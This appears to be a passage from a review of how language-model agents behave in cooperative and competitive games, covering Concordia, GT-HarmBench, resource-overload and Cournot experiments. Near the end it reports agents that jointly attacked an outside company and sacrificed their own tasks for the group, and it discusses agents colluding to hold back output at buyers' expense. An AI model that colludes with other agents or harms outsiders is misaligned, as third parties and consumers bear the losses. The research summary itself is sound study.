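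Seeing earlier rounds helped when prices had moved steadily in one direction. With β at 0.75, the error in those cases fell to about 5. When prices zigzagged toward the middle of the range, the error was still 13.9 with the longest history.

These errors are measured against the attendance that perfect reasoners would expect, not the actual attendance. An agent that expects the others to misjudge the crowd may therefore be right to give a different number.

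### Competing for a limited supply

In other situations, agents do worse when too many of them make the same choice. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) adapted the El Farol problem to agents that draw on a limited supply, such as electricity or computing power. In one setting, four agents shared a supply that could serve two. An agent that requested a unit earned 1 point if at most two agents requested one, and lost 1 point otherwise. An agent that held back earned 1 point if the supply was overloaded, and lost 1 point if it wasn't.

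Larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable agents reason alike and therefore request at the same time. Similar reasoning can help two copies of a model cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it would make overloading more likely.

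Coin tossing is a demanding standard, though, because the agents' goal was to maximise their own points. Against three coin tossers, an agent does best by requesting every time. If all four agents request with the same probability, none of them has a reason to change only when that probability is about 65%, and the supply is then overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' results were therefore close to those expected from self-interested players, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

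The larger models' result doesn't require synchronised thinking either. Four agents that each independently requested a unit 74% of the time would overload the supply just as often. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that the runs differed in more than model size, including in the personalities that the prompts assigned. When three large-model agents shared a single unit, cautious agents overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

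### Unfamiliar partners in ordinary language

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested whether agents could find mutual gains without a list of actions. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings:

- Friends choose a pub, and each prefers a different one.
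- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike, which succeeds only if enough of them do.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play small games such as the stag hunt, with time to talk in between.

An agent writes what it wants to do in its own words, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and had to sustain cooperation alongside a few of the organisers' agents. In others, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to recognise how the others already cooperated and fit in.

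The organisers scored each agent by its own result, scaled between the lowest and highest possible scores in a scenario. They designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well only by finding mutual gains. The average score was 0.426, and only five submissions clearly beat a simple baseline called the "rational agent".

An average below one half may be better than it looks. If 0 and 1 on the scale corresponded to the lowest and highest payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma, 0 and 5, two players who always cooperated would each score only 0.6.

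Smith and colleagues labelled the scenarios in advance by the skills they required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These skills matter more in groups, because an agent willing to strike gains nothing unless enough of its colleagues join.

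The skills are hard to separate, however. The organisers describe every setting except haggling as involving persuasion, so a low persuasion score may be partly because haggling was easier than the other settings.

An agent's rank also depended on its partners. The agent that came first in the main evaluation came last of six on the same rating when the finalists played one another, though it ranked fourth under three other methods. All the submissions ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the contest compared the code the teams wrote around one model and is weak evidence of what current models can do.

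### Risks rewritten as games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models and describes high-stakes situations in ordinary language, but each situation still has two players with two actions. GPT-5.1 matched risks from a public catalogue of AI risks to six games and wrote a story for each match, which left 1,535 scenarios after filtering. In one scenario, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister has to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

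Two copies of the same model played each scenario. Across 15 models, 61% of games ended in the outcome with the highest combined payoff. The table shows this percentage for each game and for four of the models:

| Game | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 98 | 59 | 18 | 8 |
| Chicken | 77 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 87 |
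| Battle of the Sexes | 47 | 68 | 40 | 57 | 50 |
| Stag hunt | 57 | 70 | 31 | 85 | 26 |
| Coordination | 80 | 91 | 81 | 89 | 85 |
| No conflict | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma but hunted stag, as an agent would if it pursued its own payoff and trusted its partner to do the same. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, cooperating more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, than in the stag hunt. An agent that gives its partner's payoff some weight but doesn't trust the partner could play this way. With the standard payoffs used earlier, it may cooperate in the dilemma because it expects the partner to defect, and hunt hare because it expects the partner to hunt hare too.

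When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they presented the prisoner's dilemmas as numbers without stories, models defected about 91% of the time.

When a model restrains itself in a story about autonomous weapons but defects in the bare game with the same payoffs, the test used so far suggests that it is obeying the wording. But the model may be giving weight to people in the story who have no move in the game, such as civilians whom a misfiring drone might kill. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the story but stating that nobody outside the two parties would be affected.

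Cobben and colleagues also tested five rule changes on six models by describing them in the prompt. A mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 points from a baseline of 62%, while contracts raised it by only 3. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, contracts changed the payoffs and worked best. In Cobben and colleagues' test, a model could get the best outcome by taking the mediator's advice, which requires little understanding.

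In the game of chicken, contracts raised the share of games ending in head-on crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, but the models' choices don't seem to account for the possibility that the other driver had been told the same thing.

### Whether simple games predict behaviour elsewhere

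The results from *GT-HarmBench* suggest that models' choices in bare payoff tables don't reliably predict their choices in stories with the same payoffs. Models defected in 91% of bare prisoner's dilemmas, but both copies cooperated in 47% of the equivalent stories.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether how models play group games is linked to how well they work in teams. They had 41 open-weight models play six group games, then put each model in teams that shared a budget while analysing data and writing a scientific report. Another model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

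The table shows how much higher or lower the grades were, in points out of 100, for a model whose behaviour in a game was one standard deviation above average. The figures allow for the models' size and their scores on general tests:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the least hard-working member sets the result | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Contributions to avert a shared loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
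| Withdrawals to improve one's own work for the team | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Taking from a common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
| Taking from a common pool, when members can punish | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Contributions to one's group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

Kumar and colleagues' results are too mixed to support their conclusion that cooperative models make better teams. Models that contributed more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

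Withdrawals are the only behaviour with a large negative association with both quality and completeness, but they are hard to interpret. Under the game's formula, withdrawing lowers the player's own payoff, so a large withdrawal is not greedy. If everyone withdraws the same amount, the teams succeed with 6 units each but not with 5. A model that withdraws more than 6 may just be wasteful, which would also hurt a team with a fixed budget.

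The analysis finds two very large effects on quality, in opposite directions, for nearly the same behaviour. This is probably because models that take a lot in one version also take a lot in the other, so the statistics can't separate the two effects. The sample of 41 models is also small for an analysis that uses 11 traits of each, however many reports the teams wrote.

One comparison in the same work comes closer to testing cause and effect. Prompting models to consider the other players' beliefs moved their play closer to the best joint result in the games. In the science teams, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 2.3 points but did not clearly change accuracy or quality.

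Results are also mixed on whether stronger models make better group members. In Kumar and colleagues' games, larger models played closer to the joint optimum, and models with a thinking mode did no worse than those without. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, by contrast, the reasoning models free-rode. Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and good outcomes, and Yadav and colleagues had found much the same when agents could help without giving anything up.

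### People outside the game

All these scores treat cooperation between the players as good, but players can also gain together at the expense of others. The Cournot experiment by Yao and colleagues is an example. The two agents there can be read as sellers who both earned more by producing less. If the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, the buyers' gain, meaning the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, is half the square of the total quantity:

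| | Sellers compete (5 units each) | Sellers hold back (3.75 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' combined profit | 50 | 56.25 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.13 |
| Everyone together | 100 | 84.38 |

Holding back is a joint gain for the sellers but a net loss once the buyers are included, since the buyers lose more than three times what the sellers gain. An agent that cares equally about itself and the other seller should produce 3.75 units. If it cares equally about the buyers too, it should produce more than 5, because the total benefit to everyone rises until the sellers together produce 15. Being generous to a partner and being generous to everyone affected therefore require opposite actions, and a researcher can't tell from a high cooperation rate which kind of generosity an agent has.

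Economists worry that pricing algorithms could learn to restrain competition, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) extends the concern to language-model agents that interact repeatedly. A test could run the sellers' game with and without the buyers' losses stated in the prompt. An agent that gives buyers any weight should produce more when the prompt states their losses.

The striking workers in the Concordia contest also gain by acting together while their boss loses, yet the contest counts striking as cooperation. Many people would approve of the strike and object to the sellers' restraint, so whether cooperation is good depends on who is affected and what they are owed, and the players' payoffs don't show either.

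Agents can make sacrifices for a group that harms outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined agents that jointly attacked an outside company. According to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), METR documented some of these agents giving up their own task success for the group.

A group can also turn one of its own members into an outsider. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents but not five. Even when agents could propose laws and vote on them, only 2.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but seldom passed them. Rehm put one such law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when a preview showed voters who would have to leave immediately, and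 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody.

Letting the agents reason at length raised the success rate to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortage of 7 per round for the whole game. Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has expelled someone. Ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, whereas every group that succeeded with longer reasoning had expelled at least one.
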